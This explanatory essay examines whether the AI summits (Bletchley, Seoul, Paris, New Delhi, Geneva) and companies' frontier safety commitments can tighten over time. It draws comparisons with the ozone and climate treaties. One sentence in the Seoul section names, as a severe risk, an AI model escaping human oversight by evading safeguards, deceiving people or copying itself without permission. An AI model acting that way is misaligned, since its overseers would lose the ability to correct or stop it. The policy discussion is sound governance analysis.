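# Whether the AI Summits and Voluntary Frontier Safety Commitments Can Become a Ratchet

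## The AI summits and what each one produced

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to handle artificial intelligence, especially its most advanced forms. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The series is not based on a treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as informal, with an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda that depends on the host. So far, the meetings have produced a handful of declarations by governments, two sets of promises by companies, and a scientific report that comes out in new editions.

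### Frontier AI and the risks that prompted the first summit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrower one might only read X-rays or play chess. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, places the frontier at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also includes certain narrower systems with harmful capabilities. Because this definition is relative, the frontier has moved far beyond the best model of November 2023 without any amendment to the text.

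Some definitions of frontier AI also include danger. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under the Bletchley wording, a model only has to be among the most capable. In practice the two definitions cover much the same models, because governments turned their attention to the frontier out of worry about danger.

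The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide for companies published shortly before Bletchley, listed the risks for discussion as misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Misuse includes using a model to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. Loss of control means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Societal harms are more diffuse, and the example governments named at Bletchley was disinformation. Governments also wrote there that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They were concerned, whatever the scenario, that developers do not fully understand what their models can do and so have trouble predicting what the next ones will do.

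Six months later, in Seoul, ministers were more specific. In the statement reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they gave two examples of a severe risk. One was a model that meaningfully helps terrorists or other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that escapes human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

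### Treaties, declarations and pledges

Governments have several ways of putting an agreement on paper, and they differ mainly in what happens to someone who breaks it.

A treaty becomes legally binding on a state that signs it and ratifies it under its own constitutional procedure. The state then owes the other Parties (the states, or the European Union, that the treaty binds) whatever the text requires. A Party that falls short has breached international law, and some treaties add a penalty, such as trade restrictions.

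A political declaration needs no ratification. Leaders or ministers agree on a text and publish it. The text is "non-binding", so a government that later ignores it has broken its word and may damage its reputation, but has broken no law. Officials also use the label as a formal category. A few days before the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) went to the member states' ambassadors for approval of an "NBI", the Council's shorthand for a non-binding instrument. Such texts can still have effects. At Bletchley the governments wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met that year.

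A company pledge is even further from a treaty, because a company is not a state. Governments may draft the pledge with the companies, announce the list of names and host the ceremony, as the British and South Korean governments did in 2024. But a company that breaks its pledge has not breached an agreement between states, and the pledge itself does not give any regulator the power to fine it.

Much of what companies have pledged concerns safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. At the core of a framework are if-then rules. For example, if a model can give serious help in making a biological weapon, then stated safeguards must be in place before the company releases it. The "if" half is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. The company tests each new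 model to see how close it comes to the threshold. Ordinary precautions are enough for a model below it, but once a model crosses it, the company might have to block requests about dangerous pathogens and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) more closely. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back. In its 2023 guide, the UK government called this process "responsible capability scaling", in which companies fix thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each, and are prepared to pause development or deployment if the measures are missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve developers had published by December 2025.

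### The summits in order

| Summit | Dates | Host | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration; chair's statement on safety testing |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on safety science; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies) |
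| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (companies) |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet |

**Bletchley.** The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the British hosts called the meeting to work out next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. On the opening day, the UK government (2023) announced in a press release that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The hosts most wanted people to notice that the United States and China were among them. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

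The second day was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, lists leaders from ten countries and the EU alongside executives from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It does not list China. The summit also had two lasting results. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. That report was the forerunner of today's International AI Safety Report. Ministers had also launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and researches their risks. Several other governments later set up their own.

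**Seoul.** This summit produced more documents than any other in the series, and the texts had different signatories. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex in which they promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, in which they planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that China took part in person, but the Chinese government signed neither text.

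A Chinese company did sign something. On the opening day the UK government announced that 16 firms had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list ran from Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI to Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The copy of the text in AGORA

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in an online archive of AI policy documents, committed the companies to publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds for intolerable risk. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, summed up the aim as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". The UK government's official page of the same title (2024) records an addition to the list of companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the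 Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

**Paris.** The French summit was much larger. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists participants from over 100 countries, including heads of government, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The agenda went beyond safety, and the resulting statement addresses inclusion, sustainability and access to AI as well as trust. The statement covers only civil uses of AI, as it says the earlier summits did. Founding members also launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. The Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* says the platform is meant to connect public and private projects and narrow the gap between countries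 in access to digital technology.

Counts of the signatories vary slightly. Business Standard (2025) gave 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 61 countries plus the two unions. The total drew less attention than the refusals to sign by the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series fifteen months earlier.

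**New Delhi.** The United States and the United Kingdom returned to the list a year later. The New Delhi Declaration came out late on a Saturday, later than people at the summit expected, with endorsements from both the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune counted 88 countries and international organisations. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, including the United Kingdom, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The difference probably reflects late endorsements.

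The Indian hosts organised the declaration around seven themes, which they called chakras, including skills, energy use, science and access to computing. The participants took note of new voluntary schemes under several of these themes. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI concerns access to basic AI resources, and the Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration describes both as "voluntary and non-binding".

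Companies also made promises in New Delhi, but on a different subject from those in Seoul. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), citing the Indian IT minister's announcement, reported that frontier developers and Indian firms agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments have better evidence for policy on jobs and other matters. They also agreed to work on evaluations that test models in more languages and local settings.

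**Geneva.** The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that his country would host the next summit, and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would host the following one in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust": AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Preparatory events and consultations, called the "Road to Geneva", will precede the summit.

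The Swiss government wants the 2027 Geneva AI Summit to produce partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the event, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has not announced a plan for a binding agreement. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the programme as the government's delegate.

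### The comparison with the ozone treaty

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first it only required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. Starting in 1990, the parties tightened this into a complete phase-out. People who favour starting with weak rules on AI cite the protocol as proof that such rules can be strengthened later.

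The protocol bound its Parties from the start, however, whereas nothing signed at an AI summit binds the governments or companies that signed it. Can the summit agreements and the companies' voluntary commitments still become stricter over time, and what would stop governments and companies from loosening them again?

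## What a ratchet is, and the case for starting weak

A mechanical ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn one way but not back. Writers on international agreements use the word for rules that get stricter over time, and often for any agreement that ended up stronger than it began. That usage suits past agreements, but an arrangement only a few years old has to be judged by how it works now, because nobody can yet see how it will end. A ratchet in this narrower sense passes three tests.

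1. Scheduled review: the members have fixed a date on which they will check whether everyone has kept the existing terms, and whether those terms are still enough.
2. A route from review to stricter terms: if the answer is "not enough", somebody has the power to turn it into a new obligation, under a procedure that the members agreed beforehand.
3. Resistance to backsliding: something makes the terms harder to loosen than to keep, such as a legal rule, a penalty, or money that firms have already spent on complying.

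The early history of climate diplomacy shows that an arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail another. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010), a paper for the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, recounts how governments wrote only a loose aim for rich countries' emissions into the UN climate convention of 1992, but also required a review, at their first conference, of whether the commitments were adequate. That review, in 1995, led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for developed countries. So the convention had a scheduled review and a route to stricter terms, but nothing in its design prevented a later return to weaker ones. When it came to a second round of targets, some developed countries refused unless the United States and the large emerging economies also accepted commitments. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 ended with a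 non-binding accord, much like the system of voluntary pledges that some governments had wanted in 1992.

Resistance to backsliding is a matter of degree. Bodansky and Diringer point out that even the European Union had a serious setback in 1966, when its members limited the majority voting provided for in their founding treaty. Integration still deepened afterwards. An arrangement can therefore slip once and still be a ratchet, but not if its members can loosen the terms whenever they like.

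### Three things that look like a ratchet

Meetings can recur for decades without tightening any commitments. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a form of international governance built on continual updating and revision, with open participation. Such revision can be valuable, but it can loosen commitments as well as tighten them. Summits that produce a new text every year without checking what became of the last one do not even review their commitments.

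Strengthening a rule once, even successfully, does not make it a ratchet, because one step is no reason to expect another. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, 24 years later, governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, which port inspectors could check. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance with the tank rule was close to perfect, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite it as a case where enforcement made the difference.

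Codification, the writing of a voluntary practice into binding law, is also easy to confuse with a ratchet. In the late 1980s governments set up a voluntary system under which exporters of hazardous chemicals needed the importing country's informed consent, and the Rotterdam Convention made the procedure binding in 1998. Breaking a binding rule has more serious consequences than breaking a promise, so codification may make backsliding less likely. But a legislature can also write a weak promise into law and then leave it unchanged for thirty years, or repeal it.

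### The argument, step by step

The argument for starting with weak rules to get strict ones is roughly that many governments will sign a text that requires little of them. Once they have joined, they would exchange information, learn whether the others keep their word, and build institutions such as a secretariat or a scientific panel. All this would make stricter terms easier and less risky to accept, so governments would then adopt them.

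International lawyers commonly use this approach in framework conventions. Ivers, in an article on the website of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that such a convention mostly records governments' shared concern about a problem, with the understanding that they will make precise commitments later, often in a protocol. But this understanding does not bind them, and each step of the argument can fail.

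The evidence partly supports the claim that a weak text wins wide participation. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, examined which features of more than 200 global environmental treaties went with more ratifications. Treaties with specific obligations, such as numerical targets, attracted fewer countries. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes raised participation substantially. The study covers only treaties that governments managed to conclude, so it may leave out the hardest problems. Even so, its results weaken the case for leaving everything soft at the start, because drafters who want members may have to be vague about targets but don't necessarily have to give up monitoring. A soft text can also fail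 to win members, as when the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit.

**Participation builds trust, information and institutions.** The best examples are European. When governments signed a convention on long-range air pollution in 1979, they disagreed about how bad acid rain was. They agreed to monitor and study emissions rather than cut them. Bodansky and Diringer credit that research with reducing the uncertainty and opening the way to detailed protocols on individual pollutants. Trust took longer to build at the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued only nine judgments by 1970. At first, states could choose whether to accept its compulsory jurisdiction, and many held back until they had seen how it behaved. By 2010 every member had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year.

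Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, doubts that membership does so much to change governments' minds. Governments outside an agreement can read the same research as those inside it, perhaps a little later. Many long deliberations have changed nobody's mind, such as the talks between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. The Court's history could also be explained by which states joined early, since they may have been the ones already willing to be judged.

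**Trust and information can make stricter terms easier to agree on**, depending on what was holding governments back. If they were unsure that acid rain did much harm, a monitoring network could settle the matter. But often each government already knows that a problem is serious and would still rather let the others pay for solving it. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each does better by cheating, whatever the rest do. More information does not remove the temptation to cheat, and stricter terms increase it. Downs gives the example of an environmental agreement that a state could save money by breaking. Deterring a violation that saves twenty million dollars takes a larger penalty than deterring one that saves two million.

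In his account, the cost usually falls because of technology. The governments that regulated marine pollution in the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based drilling fluids after water-based substitutes appeared. Substitutes also mattered for the ozone treaty. This is a problem for anyone hoping that summits alone will produce stricter commitments, since the change that makes strict terms affordable may come from outside the negotiations.

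Downs also tested whether stricter terms follow a soft start. He and his colleagues picked fourteen of fifty environmental agreements that began with wide membership, undemanding commitments, decisions by near-unanimity and no coercive enforcement. They compared these with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. For each agreement, they estimated how much members had changed their behaviour since signing. The median change was 53 per cent larger for the small-start agreements than for the soft-start ones, and nearly a third of the soft-start agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the small-start agreements also grew by 308 per cent on average, roughly quadrupling.

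The sample is tiny, and Downs himself calls the scale crude. He controlled for the number of members, but the seven agreements differed from the fourteen in both how they admitted members and how strictly they enforced their terms, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Governments may also have chosen strict rules where the problem was already easier. More than two-thirds of the soft-start agreements still achieved something, but a substantial minority achieved nothing, so a weak start does not reliably lead to progress.

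### Three objections and the replies to them

Supporters of soft agreements often point out that states mostly keep them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that states choose the treaties they sign, so high compliance may show only that a treaty asked for little. They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the school orchestras. She hears few wrong notes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals do not matter, overlooking that the orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

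They propose measuring a treaty's depth instead, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure some famous agreements look shallow. SALT II, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, was compatible with a 50 to 70 per cent rise in each side's nuclear weapons. They even doubt the depth of the Montreal Protocol, and cite economists who thought it largely put in writing cuts that producers were already prepared to make.

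They also modelled why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Suppose two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its tariff for a while. With the values they chose, a 5 per cent reduction holds if the retaliation lasts two periods. A larger reduction makes cheating more tempting, so the retaliation must last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but larger reductions need stronger enforcement wherever each side can gain by cheating.

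The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose work was one of the targets of this criticism, held that most violations come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, so help and discussion work better than punishment. A defender of starting weak can also answer that the agreement was meant to be shallow at first. Downs and his co-authors accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but doubt that it can go much further without more. In world trade and European integration, where they saw agreements steadily deepen, members strengthened enforcement at the same time. An observer of a weak agreement should therefore pay less attention to how many members comply than to whether the penalties grow along with the demands.

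Another worry about wide membership is that each reluctant country that joins may weaken the terms. Suppose eleven countries are ranked from least to most by how much they want to pollute, and those that join an agreement must all adopt the level their middle member prefers. If all eleven join, they get the sixth country's preference. If only the five cleanest join, they get the third's, which is stricter, so a group of enthusiasts would seem to do better on its own.

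Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this result depends on making everyone adopt the same policy. In his model, countries bargain over a separate policy level for each member. In one example with five countries, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five brings the total down to about 2.2. If the four leave out the fifth, the total is about 3.5, because the fifth still emits its 2 units and the four cut less than they would in the five-country treaty, since they get less in return.

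Gilligan acknowledges a gap in his model. He assumes that if any invited country refuses, there is no treaty and bargaining starts again, so no country can stay out and still enjoy the benefits. Real treaties usually enter into force without everyone, and in his example the fifth country would be better off outside. The trade-off may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it is present when a large group of states concludes its initial trade agreement, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If the same holds outside trade, a large group that starts with a weak agreement could strengthen it later.

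The hardest objection to test is that a weak text may take the place of a strong one. Ministers can point to a signed document, public pressure eases, and the next few years go into carrying out an agreement that demands very little. Downs and his co-authors say this happened with the plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. Downs later described the problem as an opportunity cost, asking how much more slowly European integration would have gone if France and Germany had begun with a loose agreement that Britain found unthreatening. The states that wanted to ban landmines in 1997 decided not to wait for Russia, China and the other holdouts.

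Bodansky and Diringer see the opposite danger. They suggest that the climate negotiators had moved faster than governments would accept, and that continuing to push for binding targets could lead to repeated failures and discredit the whole process. Both sides are comparing what happened with a treaty that nobody negotiated, so neither can prove its case. Which side is right depends largely on whether a smaller group could achieve anything by itself. Downs accepts that it sometimes cannot, for instance in security, where leaving out a few difficult states may defeat the purpose.

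### The Paris climate agreement

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is the hard case for the argument. It has nearly universal membership and a timetable for becoming stricter, but each country decides how much to do. Company safety frameworks are similar in that each developer writes its own.

The agreement is a treaty, and its Parties have a legal duty to submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. They must pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the pledge, but they have no legal duty to achieve it. Under Article 4, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The negotiators chose "will" for this provision and used "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, for other duties. Halfway between pledges, the Parties conduct a global stocktake to assess their collective progress towards the agreement's goals, including keeping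 warming well below 2 °C. The first ended in December 2023, in time to inform the pledges due in 2025, and the next is due in 2028. Separately, technical experts review what each country reports about its own progress and identify areas for improvement.

This is about as thorough as scheduled review gets in diplomacy. The route to stricter terms is much weaker. The stocktake measures only the collective total, so it can show that the world is off course but not require any particular country to do more. Each government then writes its own next pledge. Resistance to backsliding depends almost entirely on reputation. A country may revise its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but nobody can penalise a country that weakens its pledge or misses it. A Party can also leave on a year's notice. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January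 2026.

Still, reputation might be enough. Governments dislike criticism, and the cycle gives other governments a regular occasion to criticize them. But it is hard to tell whether reputation is enough, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the agreement.

### What happened when researchers tested pledge and review

Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, noted in a symposium presentation (Barrett, 2015) that in theory the review process is "cheap talk" and should not affect behaviour. Earlier experiments, however, had found that people respond to approval and disapproval even when it costs them nothing. He and Astrid Dannenberg therefore ran a laboratory experiment with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five, and reported the results in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg,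 2016).

Each player received five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the five players. Contributing therefore helped the other players but cost the contributor 5 cents for a black chip and 95 cents for a red one. If the group contributed fifty or fewer of its hundred chips, every player lost €20. Above fifty, the probability of the loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if the players contributed all hundred. The group had only twenty-five black chips, so the cheap contributions alone could not prevent the loss. The instructions did not mention climate change.

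The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds. The target and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see all the figures. Some groups played only this game. In the others, the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

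Review made the players promise more. When review came after the pledges or at the end, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the average of 79 in the groups without review. They also pledged more under all three kinds of review, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

Contributions, however, did not differ significantly from those in groups without any review when the grading came after the pledges or between the two rounds. When the grading came at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher on average, enough to cut the chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. That gain would be worthwhile if real, but with about ten groups of each kind, the difference fell just short of the usual standards of statistical significance.

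Higher targets raised pledges more than they raised contributions. When the target was ten chips higher, players pledged about two more chips each, but each extra chip pledged went with only about a third of a chip more contributed. Players who pledged little reliably contributed little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little. The six groups that contributed fifty chips or fewer, and so made the catastrophe certain, had pledged about 75 on average. They also had more free riders, players who contributed five chips or fewer in the first round. When the players who had been willing to cooperate saw this, they cut back too.

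The game left out some things that might make review work better in practice, such as public attention. Other omissions would make it work worse, because real pledges come in units that are hard to compare and far more than five countries make them. The most important omission for a ratchet is that players pledged only once, whereas the hope behind Paris is that pledges will rise from one cycle to the next as countries see each other deliver. The experiment does not rule that out, but it does give a reason to count deliveries separately from promises, because rising pledges could look like tightening while behaviour hardly changed.

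Other researchers have tried changing what negotiators bargain over. In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) simulated climate talks with Model United Nations associations. Their results support the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal that countries negotiate one common commitment, such as a uniform carbon price, instead of each offering its own.

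Barrett and Dannenberg were willing to keep pledge and review, since they found no sign that it harmed cooperation. But they wanted governments to add agreements that deal with particular gases or sectors and give reluctant countries a reason to join. Governments were already negotiating one candidate, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases.

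## How the ozone treaty tightened its own controls

Governments adopted the hydrofluorocarbon amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. They did not need a new treaty because the original Montreal Protocol included procedures for tightening its controls, which the Parties had been using since 1990.

### From research to limits

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best-known chemicals that damage it are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which firms began using on a large scale in the 1930s, at first in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (du Toit, 2024) reports that nobody had observed this outside a laboratory,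 and that governments disagreed about whether to act before they had proof.

Governments started with research. A UN conference adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer in 1977, and in March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Convention is a binding treaty, but its duties are general. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a report from a service that covers UN environmental talks, summarises them as cooperation on monitoring, research and data exchange, with no obligation to use less of any chemical. Parties also had to take "appropriate measures" against harm from damage to the ozone layer, but the term was not defined. They also had to keep reviewing how the Convention was working and consider whether its aims required further action.

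The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the first limits. The original *Article 2*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, required developed countries to hold their use of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989. They then had to cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The text required only a freeze for halons, a family of fire-fighting chemicals, and developing countries that used little of either could wait ten years. Negotiators agreed on these figures before scientists had conclusive evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone losses over Antarctica. The most direct evidence until then came from an expedition in August 1987, weeks before the signing.

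The treaty also made the cut to 50 per cent the default. It would take effect in 1998 unless two-thirds of the Parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents would have had to assemble that majority to stop the cut.

### How a stricter schedule becomes law

The Parties can use an adjustment to change the schedule for a chemical that the Protocol already controls. Articles 2(9) and 6 set out the four steps of this process.

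1. **Assessment.** Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, the Parties must assess the controls from 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand, and each panel has a year to report.
2. **Proposal.** The Secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all Parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
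3. **Decision.** The Parties try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, they can vote as a last resort.
4. **Entry into force.** The decision binds every Party, including any that opposed it, normally six months after the UN formally notifies them. No parliament has to ratify it.

The Parties set up four review panels for the first assessment, according to a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat. There are now three, because the panels on technology and economics merged. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Bulletin, lists them as the Scientific Assessment Panel, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The first tracks the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it, the second studies how ultraviolet radiation affects people and ecosystems, and the third works out where industry could replace a chemical, and at what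 cost. The Parties also influence what the panels study. At their 2023 meeting, they adopted a decision on possible areas of focus for the reports due in 2026, according to SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023).

The rule for voting on adjustments has changed once. In 1987 an adjustment needed two-thirds of the Parties voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the large industrial economies a veto, because Parties that together used more than half could block any change. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced the consumption test. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes, but these must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The Parties have never voted. When they could not agree on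 a committee's members in 2025, the head of the Secretariat hoped to avoid what would have been the first vote under the Protocol, and in July 2026 they settled the matter by acclamation. The rule may still affect negotiations, since a government that rejects every compromise knows that the others could outvote it.

An adjustment cannot add a chemical to the treaty; that takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Amendments can also take longer to enter into force. At the London meeting of June 1990, the Parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed twenty ratifications and took until August 1992. If the Parties later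 use an adjustment to bring forward the date for a chemical that an amendment added, the new date binds only the states that have accepted the amendment.

### One country's CFCs in 1996

The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told delegates in London that the 1987 schedule of a freeze followed by a halving would not save the ozone layer. He said industrial, scientific and governmental committees had all accepted this. The Parties agreed to cut use of the main CFCs to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from 1995, 15 per cent from 1997 and zero from 2000.

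Several governments wanted to go faster and declared they would phase out CFCs by 1997. The European Commission said it had accepted the schedule reluctantly. But the new text also required the Parties to review the situation in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". They did so in Copenhagen that November. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) set a limit of 25 per cent from 1994 and zero from 1996. Within two and a half years, all the Parties had accepted an earlier date than the one those governments had declared.

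Suppose a developed country used 100,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1986 and produced the same amount. These figures are already weighted, as the treaty requires, by how much ozone each chemical can destroy. The table shows how much the country could use and produce in 1996 under each version of the treaty.

| Schedule | Limit that applied in 1996 | Use allowed | Production allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
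| Montreal, 1987 | 80% of 1986 level | 80,000 tonnes | 90,000 tonnes |
| London, 1990 | 50% of 1986 level | 50,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero | None, except for agreed essential uses | 15,000 tonnes, plus agreed essential uses |

The production limits are higher because developed countries could make extra CFCs, equal to 10 or 15 per cent of their 1986 production, to meet the basic needs of developing countries. The 1987 text also let them use this allowance to move production between Parties for efficiency. The allowance did not increase the amount a country could use at home. The treaty measures consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so any extra production has to be exported.

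The limit of zero applied to new supply, and the Parties did not count recycled CFCs as production, so people could still run old refrigerators. The Parties could also exempt uses they agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers. The London phase-out of CFCs had no such exemption. The Parties added it when they brought the phase-out date forward by four years.

The gap between the schedules is larger over several years. From 1996 to 2000, the country could have used 325,000 tonnes under the 1987 schedule, 95,000 under the London schedule, and none beyond the exemptions under the Copenhagen schedule. After 2000, the 1987 schedule would have allowed 50,000 tonnes a year indefinitely.

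The Parties also took a small step backwards when they rewrote the schedule in London, dropping the cut to 80 per cent that the 1987 text had set for July 1993. Between then and the end of 1994, the country could have used 150,000 tonnes under the London terms, compared with 120,000 under the original ones. London's stricter limit for 1995 would have made up the difference by the end of that year, and Copenhagen cut the 1994 limit to 25 per cent before most of the extra allowance could be used. Still, the Parties had used an adjustment to loosen a near-term limit as part of a bargain that was much stricter overall.

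These are legal limits, and actual use was often lower. Many developed countries told the London meeting that their national programmes were already well ahead of the Protocol's dates. For those countries, the adjustments partly formalized cuts they were already making, which fits the doubts of Downs and his co-authors about how much the treaty demanded. But some delegations also reported that setting deadlines had encouraged industry to look for replacements, so the schedule may have caused some of the decline, though the meeting's report does not show how much.

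### Reports, meetings and missed targets

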